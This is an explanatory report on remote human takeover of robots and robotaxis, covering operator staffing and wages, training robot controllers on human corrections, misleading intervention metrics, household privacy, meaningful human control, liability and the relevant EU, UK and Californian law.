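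The queueing example assumed that robots call for help independently, but a power cut can stop many of them at once. If ten robots with one operator stop together and each needs two minutes of help, the average wait is 9 minutes and the last robot waits 18.

A blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 created a backlog of requests for human help from Waymo's cars. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the blackout caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

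Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The cars seem to have stopped and requested help, as their designers intended. But a stopped car is safe only if it isn't blocking anyone. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. Answering each car's request separately doesn't help much with working out that order.

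Staffing for such an event is expensive. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) modelled remote operators for driverless taxis whose requests arrive in groups. With 1,000 taxis and requests arriving 500 at a time, the most extreme group size modelled, the fleet needed no more operators than vehicles. That is better than putting a driver in every taxi, but far short of one agent for every 43 vehicles.

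*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) shows that staffing for average demand can leave far too few remote operators when many vehicles stop at once. It cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 operators could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. The 397-hour figure comes from how often Waymo's test vehicles disengaged in California in 2018, not from measured requests for remote help. Americans drive 101 billion hours a year, which puts an average of about 11.5 million vehicles on the road at any moment. If they all stopped at once, each operator would have about 600 vehicles to help, which would take about 50 hours at five minutes each, even with every operator on duty.

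Better software could leave companies shorter of staff when many cars need help at once. Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile than they used to, and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. If a company halves its staff because ordinary requests have halved, it can handle an ordinary day as well as before, but it has half as many people for the next blackout.

### Who does the work

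The operators in Manila earn $250 to $315 a month, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, another summary of the Rest of World investigation. SoraNews24 (2022) reported that Telexistence had advertised for robot pilots in Japan at 1,450 yen an hour. At 150 yen to the dollar, a 160-hour month would pay about $1,550, roughly five or six times as much as the Manila operators earn. At Manila wages, Telexistence could afford more operators per robot than a company that hires in Tokyo.

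Outsource Accelerator also mentions cybersickness from the headsets and worries about job security. It doesn't count how many operators feel ill, but reports from working operators are still valuable because the headset experiments described earlier lasted a couple of hours at most. The worry about jobs is reasonable, since the operators' sessions help train the software that may replace them.

The robotaxi companies described much more formal conditions to Markey's office, but he had asked about fatigue, and they had a strong incentive to describe careful management. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. May Mobility's work 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and half an hour for lunch. Tesla's do about 7.5 hours of active work and work at most five days in a row. Waymo's shifts last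 nine hours, some of them overnight, and agents can log out when they are tired. The system then sends requests to someone else.

May Mobility's breaks come closest to the half-hour limit on effective watching that Bainbridge reported, although 75 minutes is still more than twice that limit. Waymo's agents avoid the problem because they don't watch vehicles between requests. But Waymo measures them partly on how quickly they handle each request, and it immediately withdraws their certification for mistakes until they have retrained. An agent who takes an extra five seconds to look around before answering may avoid a mistake but will score worse on speed.

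## Training robots on human takeovers

A human takeover solves the robot's immediate problem. If the company keeps the recording, it can also train the robot's controller to handle that problem without help next time. The recording shows a situation in which the controller went wrong and how a person responded. Ordinary training data contain few examples of either.

### Why good demonstrations aren't enough

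Developers usually train vision-language-action models (VLAs) by imitation. Skilled operators demonstrate a task many times, and the model learns to predict their next movement. Because the operators make few mistakes, the demonstrations contain few recoveries. If the robot grips a cup slightly off-centre, for example, the cup can tilt in a way that no demonstration covers. *π∗0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of a VLA that learned partly from takeovers, explains that one mistake like this makes a bigger one more likely, and that such errors compound until the task fails.

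Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bounds on this effect. Suppose a task takes *T* steps, and the controller errs with probability *ε* per step in situations from the demonstrations. Any step could bring the first error, and every step after it could then go wrong too. The expected number of extra bad steps can therefore be as high as

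*T*²*ε*.

Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The controller drives, an expert labels every situation it reaches with the right action, and the developer adds the labels to the training data, retrains and repeats. If the controller then errs with probability *ε* in the situations it gets itself into, the expected number of extra bad steps is at most

*uTε*.

Here *u* is the largest number of steps that one wrong action can spoil if an expert takes over immediately afterward. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the first bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 bad steps. If *u* is 3, the second bound is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3 bad steps. Doubling the task's length raises the first bound to 40 and the second only to 0.6.

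These bounds are worst cases, and theorists have since revisited how errors grow with task length, for example in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). The comparison also slightly favors DAgger, because a low error rate is harder to reach in the messy situations the controller gets itself into than in an expert's demonstrations. DAgger's advantage also depends on *u*, and can disappear when a mistake can't be corrected. If the robot drops a wine glass, even an expert can't save the task, so *u* can be nearly as large as *T* and the second bound is no better than the first.

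The original DAgger is now mostly of historical interest. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where labelling every situation is easy. A person can't comfortably do that for a robot arm they aren't controlling. In a later variant, human-gated DAgger, the person watches, takes over when they see fit, and labels situations by acting in them. A takeover service produces this kind of data in normal operation. But the person labels only what happens after they step in, so DAgger's guarantee no longer strictly applies.

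The Hand-in-the-Loop results are some direct evidence that an hour of takeovers can teach a controller more than another hour of demonstrations.

### The training loop

Turning takeovers into a better controller takes five steps:

1. The robot works with its current controller and records its camera images and movements.
2. A person takes over when something goes wrong and fixes it.
3. People or software label the recording: which movements were the robot's, which were the person's, which were mistakes, and whether the task succeeded.
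4. The developer retrains the controller on the new recordings together with older ones.
5. The developer tests the new controller and installs it on the robots, which then make different mistakes.

The older recordings in step 4 matter because a controller that trains only on recent corrections can lose skills it already had. *HELP* mixes takeovers, the robots' own good work and the original demonstrations in roughly equal parts. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Physical Intelligence's announcement, restarts every round from the same pre-trained model instead of the latest version, to help prevent gradual drift. Neither precaution guarantees that a new controller can still do everything the old one could, so step 5 needs a test on old tasks as well as new ones.

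### The moments before the takeover

Step 3 largely determines whether the robot learns the correction or the mistake. The controller used by Amin and colleagues issues 50 commands a second. If an operator needs two seconds to react, the last 100 commands before the takeover probably include the error. A robot that imitates the whole recording will learn to make the mistake and then fix it.

The robot's mistake may happen long before the operator takes over, so the easiest solution, deleting the last few seconds before each takeover, can miss it. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle and fails much later, when it tries to insert the holder. Deleting only the last few seconds would remove the insertion attempts and keep the bad grasp. If the operator stepped in early as a precaution, it would also remove good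 movements.

Amin and colleagues keep the mistakes and label them. They train a second model, called a value function, to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 130. The prediction should have fallen to 90, so those movements set the robot back 40 steps. Software compares this gain or loss with a threshold for the task, and labels the movements "positive" if they did better than the threshold and "negative" if they did not. The VLA receives the label as text during training. When the robot works, the VLA always receives "positive", which steers it towards the better movements.

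Human corrections get a "positive" label whatever the value function predicts. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same rule to humanoids in shops. Amin and colleagues call the rule reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but this is a big assumption for robots that are hard to operate. According to *ROVE* (2026), corrections recorded on humanoids are often poor, and a robot trained on them as if they were expert work can learn the operator's hesitation and errors. *ROVE* therefore uses a value function to learn selectively from recordings of mixed quality. Developers should probably at least discard the first moments of a takeover, when the operator is still looking around.

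The recording may also contain movements that the operator didn't command. When the network briefly loses the operator's commands, the VLA in *HELP* fills the gaps with its own predictions. Unless the recording marks those movements, the robot could later train on these predictions as if they were human corrections.

### HELP's twelve robots

In *HELP*, a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory keeps its teleoperator at the headset full-time because training a good one can take weeks or months. The floor operator forces a takeover by pressing a key on a portable keyboard. This person watches twelve robots at once, so they also see which failures recur and can arrange the next scene to provoke them and collect more corrections.

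Each key press also provides training data for the alarm that predicts when a robot needs a takeover. The camera image at that moment becomes an example of a robot in trouble, and images from ordinary operation become examples of robots that don't need help.

The team also wanted to use runs in which nobody intervened. These get messier as robots learn to recover, because a robot may fumble, recover, fumble again and still succeed. Training on the whole run would teach it to repeat the fumbles. A model called VLAC-CUT therefore estimates the robot's progress throughout each video and cuts the run into segments in which the robot makes progress, recovers, idles or causes a failure. Training keeps the first two kinds and drops the others. The team found no reliable way to use the dropped segments as negative examples. The text labels of Amin and colleagues are meant to do this.

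VLAC-CUT identifies setbacks better than the alternatives but still makes many errors, so some setbacks probably remain after cutting. On unfamiliar videos, its average precision (a measure of how well it ranked real setbacks above everything else) was 39%, compared with 22% for the best alternative.

The team tested the method on four laboratory tasks with the VLA π0.5. In each round, they trained two controllers on the original demonstrations and the human takeovers. They also trained one of the two on the segments in which the robots acted on their own. Round 2 started with the better controller from round 1.

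| Success rate | Before | Round 1, takeovers | Round 1, takeovers and robots' segments | Round 2, takeovers | Round 2, takeovers and robots' segments | Takeovers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 35% | 45% | 60% | 80% | 443 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% | 40% | 45% | 60% | 90% | 302 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% | 45% | 55% | 70% | 95% | 652 |
| Set up a magnetic stirrer | 55% | 70% | 90% | n/a | n/a | 230 |

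Training on takeovers alone raised the success rate by 10 to 15 percentage points per round, and adding the robots' own segments increased that gain to between 15 and 45. This is good evidence that the robots' segments are worth keeping, but not that cutting the runs matters, because the team didn't train a controller on the same runs uncut. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per controller, so a difference of 5 or 10 points could easily be chance.

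After round 1, successful refrigerator runs slowed from 72 seconds to 85, because the robot had learned to recover from mistakes but still made them. After round 2, they took 67 seconds, and the robot completed 42 tasks an hour, up from 10.

*HELP* defines human efficiency as improvement per unit of human labour and time, but it reports takeovers rather than hours for its experiments. Each percentage point of success took about 5 takeovers for the microplate reader, 7 for the refrigerator and 11 for the test tubes. If a takeover lasted one minute, the refrigerator's 443 would add up to more than seven hours of teleoperation. The total labour is greater because it also includes the teleoperator's waiting time, the floor operator's whole shift and the work of the people who marked some 375,000 points in videos to train and test VLAC-CUT. A company could reuse that marking work for other tasks.

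### Takeovers and practice in π∗0.6

Amin and colleagues combined takeovers with reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. Their robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. On espresso and the hardest laundry, they completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as they did with the same model trained on demonstrations, and failures fell by about half.

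The final success rate for espresso was above 90%. If failures halved, as in the paper's account, the earlier rate must have been around 80%. Physical Intelligence claimed in its announcement that espresso success more than doubled, which would put the earlier rate below 50%. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the paper's more modest one is safer to rely on.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from takeovers. The box-folding robot had two rounds of training, each using 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with takeovers. Its output per hour fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second, when it folded and labelled about 90% of boxes in time. But the robot that folded T-shirts and shorts succeeded more than 90% of the time after one round without takeovers. In another test without takeovers, a robot that had often folded a shirt with its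 collar facing down folded it correctly 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts.

Amin and colleagues conclude that corrections are useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. They don't expect corrections to fix everything, because stepping in disrupts the task, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections don't make a robot faster. Practice can make it faster, but that means letting the robot fail, perhaps hundreds of times. This is acceptable when the robot is handling a T-shirt but not a pan of hot oil, so takeovers should stay valuable for longest in tasks where failure does serious damage.

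### Whether takeovers can make themselves unnecessary

On a fixed task, training a robot on human takeovers can reduce the need for later ones, but not always eliminate it. The robot that moved test tubes in *HELP* failed 65% of the time before training and 5% after it. The refrigerator robot, however, levelled off at 80% success. The team thinks its camera angle and mechanical design limited it, and more corrections would not change those.

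A failure that nobody notices produces no correction to train on. If a robot waters the leaves instead of the soil and nobody steps in, the company may record the run as a success and train on it. If the company also trains an alarm as in *HELP*, images from the run could end up among the alarm's examples of robots that are fine. The robot would then be more likely to repeat the mistake and the alarm less likely to detect it, and each retraining could make this worse.

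The maze experiment by Chiou and colleagues showed that operators also differ in when they step in. An operator who takes over at the first wobble records many small adjustments, so the robot never learns to get out of serious trouble. If the operator waits longer, the recordings include recoveries from serious trouble, but the robot breaks more cups. When one or two people do most of the takeovers, their habits will shape both the robot's skills and when its alarm goes off.

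The biggest obstacle is that rare failures yield little data. *HELP* used between 134 and 352 takeovers per task in each round. If household robots each did 20 tasks a day and needed help with one in 1,000, a fleet of 100 would take 100 days to collect 200 takeovers, and each time the failure rate halved, the wait would double. Those 200 takeovers might also involve 200 different problems. A floor operator can speed up collection by staging failures, but only ones that somebody has already seen. Remote operators also get less practice as failures become rarer, so their corrections may get worse while each one matters more.

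Training a robot on human takeovers is likely to eliminate common, visible and correctable failures, but it does much less to prevent rare or unnoticed ones, which most need a safeguard.

### What a falling intervention rate can hide

The obvious measure of progress is the intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a person steps in. A partner company quoted on Physical Intelligence's website says newer models have meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". This is encouraging, but the company gives no rate, and even a falling rate would be hard to interpret.

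Let *f* be the share of tasks in which the robot really needs help, *d* the share of those in which the operator steps in, and *w* the share of the other tasks in which the operator steps in unnecessarily. The intervention rate is then

*fd* + (1 − *f*)*w*.

Suppose the robot needs help with 10% of tasks, and operators respond to 90% of these and interrupt 5% of the rest. The intervention rate is 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%. A year later, it has fallen to 8.4%. The robot may have improved, so that it needs help with only 4% of tasks (3.6% + 4.8%). Or it may still need help with 10%, while more lenient operators respond to only 75% of these and interrupt 1% of the rest (7.5% + 0.9%). The second case could easily happen if the company gives each operator more robots to watch.

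Easier work has the same effect. If a robot needs help with 5% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, it needs help 22.5% of the time on an even mix. If customers learn to avoid the hard tasks, so that nine in ten are easy, the same robot needs help only 8.5% of the time. Interventions may also become more frequent as robots improve, if the company gives them harder jobs.

Telling these explanations apart takes two measurements. The first is a controlled test of how often the robot succeeds without help. The company draws a fixed set of tasks at random from real work, including hard ones, and keeps them out of the training data. The old and new controllers attempt the same tasks in random order, and the people supervising and scoring them don't know which controller is running. They intervene only to prevent harm, according to a written rule, and every intervention counts as a failure. This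 rules out easier tasks and more lenient operators as causes of the improvement. The success rates in *HELP* come fairly close to this test because they come from fixed tasks with strict time limits, but they don't measure how the robots would do in a kitchen they had never worked in.

The second measurement is an audit, in which someone reviews a random sample of the runs where nobody stepped in. In the example, the improved and unimproved robots have the same intervention rate, but missed failures make up 0.4% of all tasks for the improved robot and 2.5% for the unimproved one. In 500 reviewed runs, the auditor would expect to find about 2 missed failures by the improved robot and 14 by the unimproved one. The audit also supplies examples of the failures that takeovers leave out. For household robots, it requires the residents' consent, because strangers watch recordings of their homes.

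## Privacy, responsibility and the law

A remote operator has to see the kitchen to rescue a robot in it, and the cameras that show a slipping pan also show the letters on the table, the medicine on the shelf and anyone who walks in. Better equipment for the rescue exposes more of the home. For example, a 360-degree camera lets the operator see behind the robot, but it also shows the rest of the room. If the company keeps the session for training, it will still have the recording after the operator disconnects.

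TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a survey of its WhatsApp followers about NEO learning from data in people's homes. Of the 870 answers, 409 came from people who were unsure about the data but keen on a housekeeping robot, 340 from people who called it awful and a breach of privacy, and 48 from people who were happy to let NEO train in their home. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the survey is a weak measure of public opinion, but the objection is clearly common.

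### What 1X has promised

1X has announced four main protections for NEO's owners: consent, a light, blurring and forbidden rooms. Press accounts describe them slightly differently.

**Consent.** According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, owners use an app to set the times when operators may take control. The Jerusalem Post reports that they can also specify the tasks and block any control they haven't approved. Smartmania.cz reports that the owner lets the operator in at the start of a session. Approving each session is the stronger protection, because the owner knows somebody is about to look. If the owner only sets a window from nine to five, an operator could connect when the owner has forgotten about it. Either way, the owner consents on behalf of a partner, children and guests who may not have agreed.

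The light rings on NEO's head show when a human is in control, but they help only people who can see them and know what they mean. The rings don't show whether the robot is recording. Captain Compliance, which sells privacy-compliance services, says that NEO logs patterns in the home even when it works alone.

Ynetnews says that 1X will blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video, while The Jerusalem Post describes blurring whole figures. A person whose face is blurred can still be recognizable by their clothes or voice. The software also has to find each person before it can blur them. At 15 frames a second, a ten-minute session has 9,000 frames, so software that misses a face in 1% of them would leave it visible in 90, and one clear frame is enough to identify somebody. If the blurring happens on a server rather than on the robot, the company still receives the original video.

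Owners can mark rooms, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, that the robot may not enter under remote control. This does not limit what its cameras can see through an open door. Ynetnews does not specify whether the robot may enter and record in those rooms when its own software is in control.

None of these measures removes the risk of an intruder or a dishonest employee. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has acknowledged that security breaches are always a risk, according to The Jerusalem Post. In a 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, a doorbell and camera maker, had watched thousands of recordings of women in private spaces such as bedrooms. Access controls and a record of who watched what would protect better against such misuse than a light on the robot.

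The recordings also have commercial value to 1X. Børnich told an interviewer that without customers' data "we can't improve the product". BGR reports that owners can opt out of some data collection, but opting out doesn't stop an operator from seeing the live video.

1X made these promises before delivery, but it is bound by the contract and privacy policy that come with the robot. Captain Compliance called the privacy policy generic and found no section on the robot's video. A buyer should check whether the final documents state each protection, how long 1X keeps recordings and who else receives them. OODA Loop adds that 1X had not yet said which functions would need human help. Without this information, owners can't know how often they are agreeing to be watched.

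### When privacy gets in the way of a rescue

Protecting privacy can make a takeover less safe. An operator who sees a child as a grey blur may not notice that the child is reaching for the pan. Hiding everything except the objects in the task would protect the household's privacy better, but it would also hide anything the robot's software failed to detect. Blurring can therefore raise *q*, the probability that the task fails even with a human in control.

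Requiring consent for each session has a similar drawback, because a robot that gets into trouble while the owner is asleep can't wait for approval. A sensible compromise is for the owner to approve emergency access in advance and any other work each time. Emergency access would allow an operator only to stop the robot, make it put down what it is holding and move it to a safe position. The operator would see only the area around the robot, and the owner would get a message at once.

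Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 papers on variable autonomy in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*. They point out that the sensors a robot uses to decide when to change its level of autonomy may capture personal audio and video in a home. They offer 11 design guidelines, seven on the design process and four on the robot itself. The process guidelines include assessing ethical risks and involving people other than the user. For a care robot, that means involving relatives, care workers and doctors as well as the person it looks after.

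Little of the research in their review has done this. Most of the studies took place in simulations or artificial settings, many participants were students or members of the research team, and the studies examined only the operator's role. Separate projects have used several of the guidelines, but nobody seems to have tested whether the full set makes a robot safer or fairer.

### Why a human's presence isn't enough

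In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue that a human's presence is different from meaningful human control, because a company can put a trained person on every call and still leave that person unable to prevent harm. The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a soldier might approve each strike without enough information to judge it.

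Meaningful control has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, for example that a child's safety matters more than a clean floor. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy can meet these conditions if designers build in three values:

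- Responsibility is forward-looking. Before the robot goes to work, everyone from developer to operator knows what they have to do.
- Accountability is backward-looking. After an incident, identifiable people have to explain their decisions.
- Transparency connects the two. Each person gets the information their role requires, when they need it.

They reason that a robot can't change its level of autonomy well unless somebody has decided who may change what, when and why. Accountability requires the same decisions.

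Customers complained that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than their husbands, and Apple's representatives could say only that an algorithm had made the decision. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticized the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals. Methnani and colleagues use this case to argue that under variable autonomy, a named person could have inspected the decision, explained it and taken over.

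The example supports their point about explanations, but a customer can appeal a credit limit months later, while an appeal can't undo a physical accident such as a dropped pan. The argument shows only that good variable autonomy needs clear roles, not that building a robot with variable autonomy will produce them. A company could easily add a takeover button without writing down who is responsible for answering it. Methnani and colleagues do warn that a human may not respond, and that assuming an immediate takeover can be disastrous in high-risk situations.

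### Measuring meaningful control

If the law or a customer requires meaningful human control, someone must be able to test for it. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) presents a method for this, developed after a discussion with five experts. The experts agreed that an operator who misses a problem because of overload lacks meaningful control. One said that the operator's capacity is then lower than their responsibility. They were less concerned about unnecessary interventions, because an operator who steps in too often is at least still paying attention.

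Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) then tested a version of the method with 72 people in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*. Participants supervised a simulated firefighting robot that searched a burning building. The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, made the less sensitive ones itself and left the rest to the human. Each participant worked with two versions of the robot, one that handed over decisions rated above 3.5 and one that handed over only those rated above 5, and could reassign any decision.

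Five measures, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1, went into the score for meaningful control:

1. how much control the participant felt they had
2. how well they knew the situation
3. how well they understood the robot
4. how correctly they reassigned decisions
5. how far they understood their own moral responsibility

The final score was the lowest of the five measures, so an operator who scored 0.9 on four of them and 0.2 on understanding the robot would get 0.2. This makes sense for a safeguard, because knowing the room perfectly doesn't help an operator who can't predict what the robot will do. Understanding the robot was most often the lowest measure.

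Participants had significantly more meaningful control over the less autonomous robot, but part of this difference comes from the scoring. Earlier survey answers suggested that people became uncomfortable with a robot deciding anything rated above 4.2. The less autonomous robot handed over all such decisions, so a participant who never intervened would make no mistakes on the fourth measure. With the more autonomous robot, the same participant would miss every decision rated between 4.2 and 5. The scoring is defensible because more autonomy leaves more for a supervisor to catch, but it makes the less autonomous robot's better result unsurprising.

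Explanations didn't significantly raise the score, but people did take more decisions back from the robot, especially sensitive ones, when it described the possible consequences of each option. Only 53% of participants noticed a difference between a robot that left 71% of decisions to the human and one that left 19%. This is the most worrying result for a takeover service, because people can evidently supervise a robot without knowing how much it decides.

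The simulation was a simple grid and most participants were young and highly educated, so the scores are weak evidence about professional operators. In another approach, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) divide meaningful control into subjective, normative and moral control, and built an experiment on pandemic triage to evaluate it. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, later designed a system for a firefighting robot that proposes and explains its next destination while driving there. Such explanations could also help a remote operator who has just connected.

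### A late call and a broken oven door

Suppose a household robot is carrying a heavy pan past an oven when its grip starts to slip. The failure score rises, but the maker has set the alarm to sound only after four seconds of high scores, to avoid false alarms. After those four seconds, the robot stops and calls for help. The operator, who serves ten robots, connects 20 seconds later. The video usually lags by 0.2 seconds, but today the lag is 0.6 seconds because the home's Wi-Fi is busy.

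The operator sees the pan slipping and moves it quickly towards the counter, at 20 cm/s. At that speed, the pan is 12 cm ahead of its position in the picture. When the picture shows it 10 cm from the glass oven door, the pan has already hit the door.

| | What they could have known | What they could have done | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | That the video was lagging, if the screen displayed the delay | Moved in short steps and waited for the picture | The frames on the operator's screen, any delay warning, each command |
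| Maker | How often the alarm comes late, and that home networks slow down | Set an earlier alarm, limited the arm's speed, given the operator fewer robots | Failure scores, test results, the queue of calls, who approved the settings |
| Owner | That the Wi-Fi was weak, if the app reported it | Moved the router, or kept the robot away from hot pans | Warnings sent to the owner, permissions for the session |

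The maker has most of the responsibility. It chose the alarm delay and the number of robots per operator, and it could have made the robot slow down automatically as the lag grew. To keep the unseen movement within 2 cm, the arm could move at most 10 cm/s at the usual lag and 3.3 cm/s at a lag of 0.6 seconds. The operator's share depends on whether the screen showed the lag and whether the operator had been trained to respond to it. The owner would be partly responsible only if they had ignored a clear warning.

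One expert consulted by Verhagen and colleagues said that control is meaningful as long as either the operator or the designer can meaningfully influence the situation. In this case the operator couldn't influence it in time, but the maker could have done so months earlier.

### Logs that can settle the question

Ordinary video from the robot could easily mislead an investigator. It shows the pan approaching the door without the lag the operator experienced, so the operator looks careless. The log therefore has to record what the operator saw and when. The clocks on the robot and the operator's computer must also agree closely, since an error of half a second could reverse the recorded order of a warning and a command.

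If control was shared, the log needs to include both the human's and the software's commands, and the weight each received. Otherwise nobody can tell whose commands pushed the pan towards the glass. A record of which party held control, such as the ownership of Spot's lease, is useful but not detailed enough to show this.

Reinmund and colleagues are exploring an "ethical black box" that, like an aircraft's flight recorder, continuously stores a robot's sensor readings, movements and internal states. They want to find out how it could also record changes in autonomy. The recorder would only cover the robot, but Methnani and colleagues argue that an audit also has to examine the decisions of the organizations involved, such as who chose the four-second alarm delay and why.

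A complete recording of life in a home would itself be a serious privacy problem. One solution is to overwrite video continuously and keep only a minute or two around each alarm or takeover, while storing records of commands and delays for longer. The robot could encrypt the video so that neither the maker nor the owner can open it alone. Someone independent also needs access after an accident, because the maker would otherwise control evidence that could be used against it.

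### The moral crumple zone

Even with good logs, blame may fall on the person closest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

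Remote operators are at risk of becoming moral crumple zones, people blamed for failures they had little control over. They join when the robot is already in trouble, and a log that records "human in control" at the moment of impact makes them look responsible. Explicit roles, which Methnani and colleagues recommend, could make this worse. A company would create a moral crumple zone by contract if it made operators responsible for every movement after they accept a call.

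Operators are sometimes at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against complacency. The driver deserved some of the blame but was not the only cause.

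Responsibility should therefore depend on what a person could have known and done. An operator who ignored a clear warning with ten seconds to act deserves some blame, but in the oven door case, an operator whose screen gave no sign of the lag deserves almost none.

### What the law requires of remote human control

No single law covers remote takeover. The main rules divide by product:

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies |
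|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including autonomous mobile machines | January 20, 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles on roads | In stages, with full operation planned for the second half of 2027 |
| California's rules on driverless vehicles | Testing and use on public roads | Remote-operator rules since 2018, emergency-response duties from July 1, 2026 |

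Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override it and stop it in a safe state. A stop button that makes a humanoid robot collapse would probably not meet the last requirement. The Act also requires automatic logs. Article 14 does not limit delay or the number of robots one person may oversee.

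These duties were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The earlier of the new dates applies to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one applies to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Negotiators disagreed over how to divide responsibility for machines between the Act and the Machinery Regulation, so robot makers need to work from the amended text.

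The Machinery Regulation is more specific about remote supervision. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a "supervisory function" that sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts them to danger. The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. They must be able to see the area where it works, directly or through cameras, and the machine must not run when the function is inactive. These limits resemble those proposed above for emergency access to household robots. Folding laundry through a robot goes far beyond what this function allows, so the maker would presumably have to treat teleoperation as a separate mode with its own safety case.

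The UK's Automated Vehicles Act distinguishes the company responsible for how a vehicle drives itself from the licensed operator who oversees journeys with nobody in charge on board. The operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. Remote driving is a separate matter, and in 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government that remote drivers shouldn't be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection, and that victims should receive compensation without having to prove fault. If enacted, these recommendations would answer much of Elish's objection.

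California requires companies testing driverless cars to have a communication link between the vehicle and a trained remote operator. Under a 2024 law, companies must also give emergency workers a way to speak to a remote human, and must respond within two minutes when officials order their vehicles to leave or avoid an area. That deadline would be useful for managing a fleet during a blackout, but a robot losing its grip on a pan would need help much sooner.

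### Where household robots fall outside

The UK and Californian rules apply to vehicles on roads, so they don't cover a robot in a kitchen. The two EU laws may not cover it fully either. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use when they fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner fits this description well. It is much less clear whether a humanoid that also opens the front door is a household appliance, and its maker has an interest in claiming that it is.

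Under the AI Act, AI in a product is usually high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. A robot is therefore not automatically high-risk. A maker might avoid Article 14, which requires human oversight, by using learned software for chores and conventional software for the safety limits. The Act also exempts people who use an AI system privately from the duties it places on users, so the owner wouldn't have to arrange oversight. A company whose employees operate the robot would have a weaker claim to that exemption.

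General laws still apply. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to process footage of a guest, even if the robot's owner has agreed to the recording. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises, including those 1X has made in its announcements.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. If a robot injures someone or damages their property, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence such as logs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the robot was defective. A human operator's mistake is less certain to count as a defect in the robot, although an interface that hid the video lag probably would.

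These laws mostly help after something has gone wrong. They don't set a deadline for answering a household robot's call for help or a limit on video delay. An owner has those guarantees only if the maker writes them into the contract.
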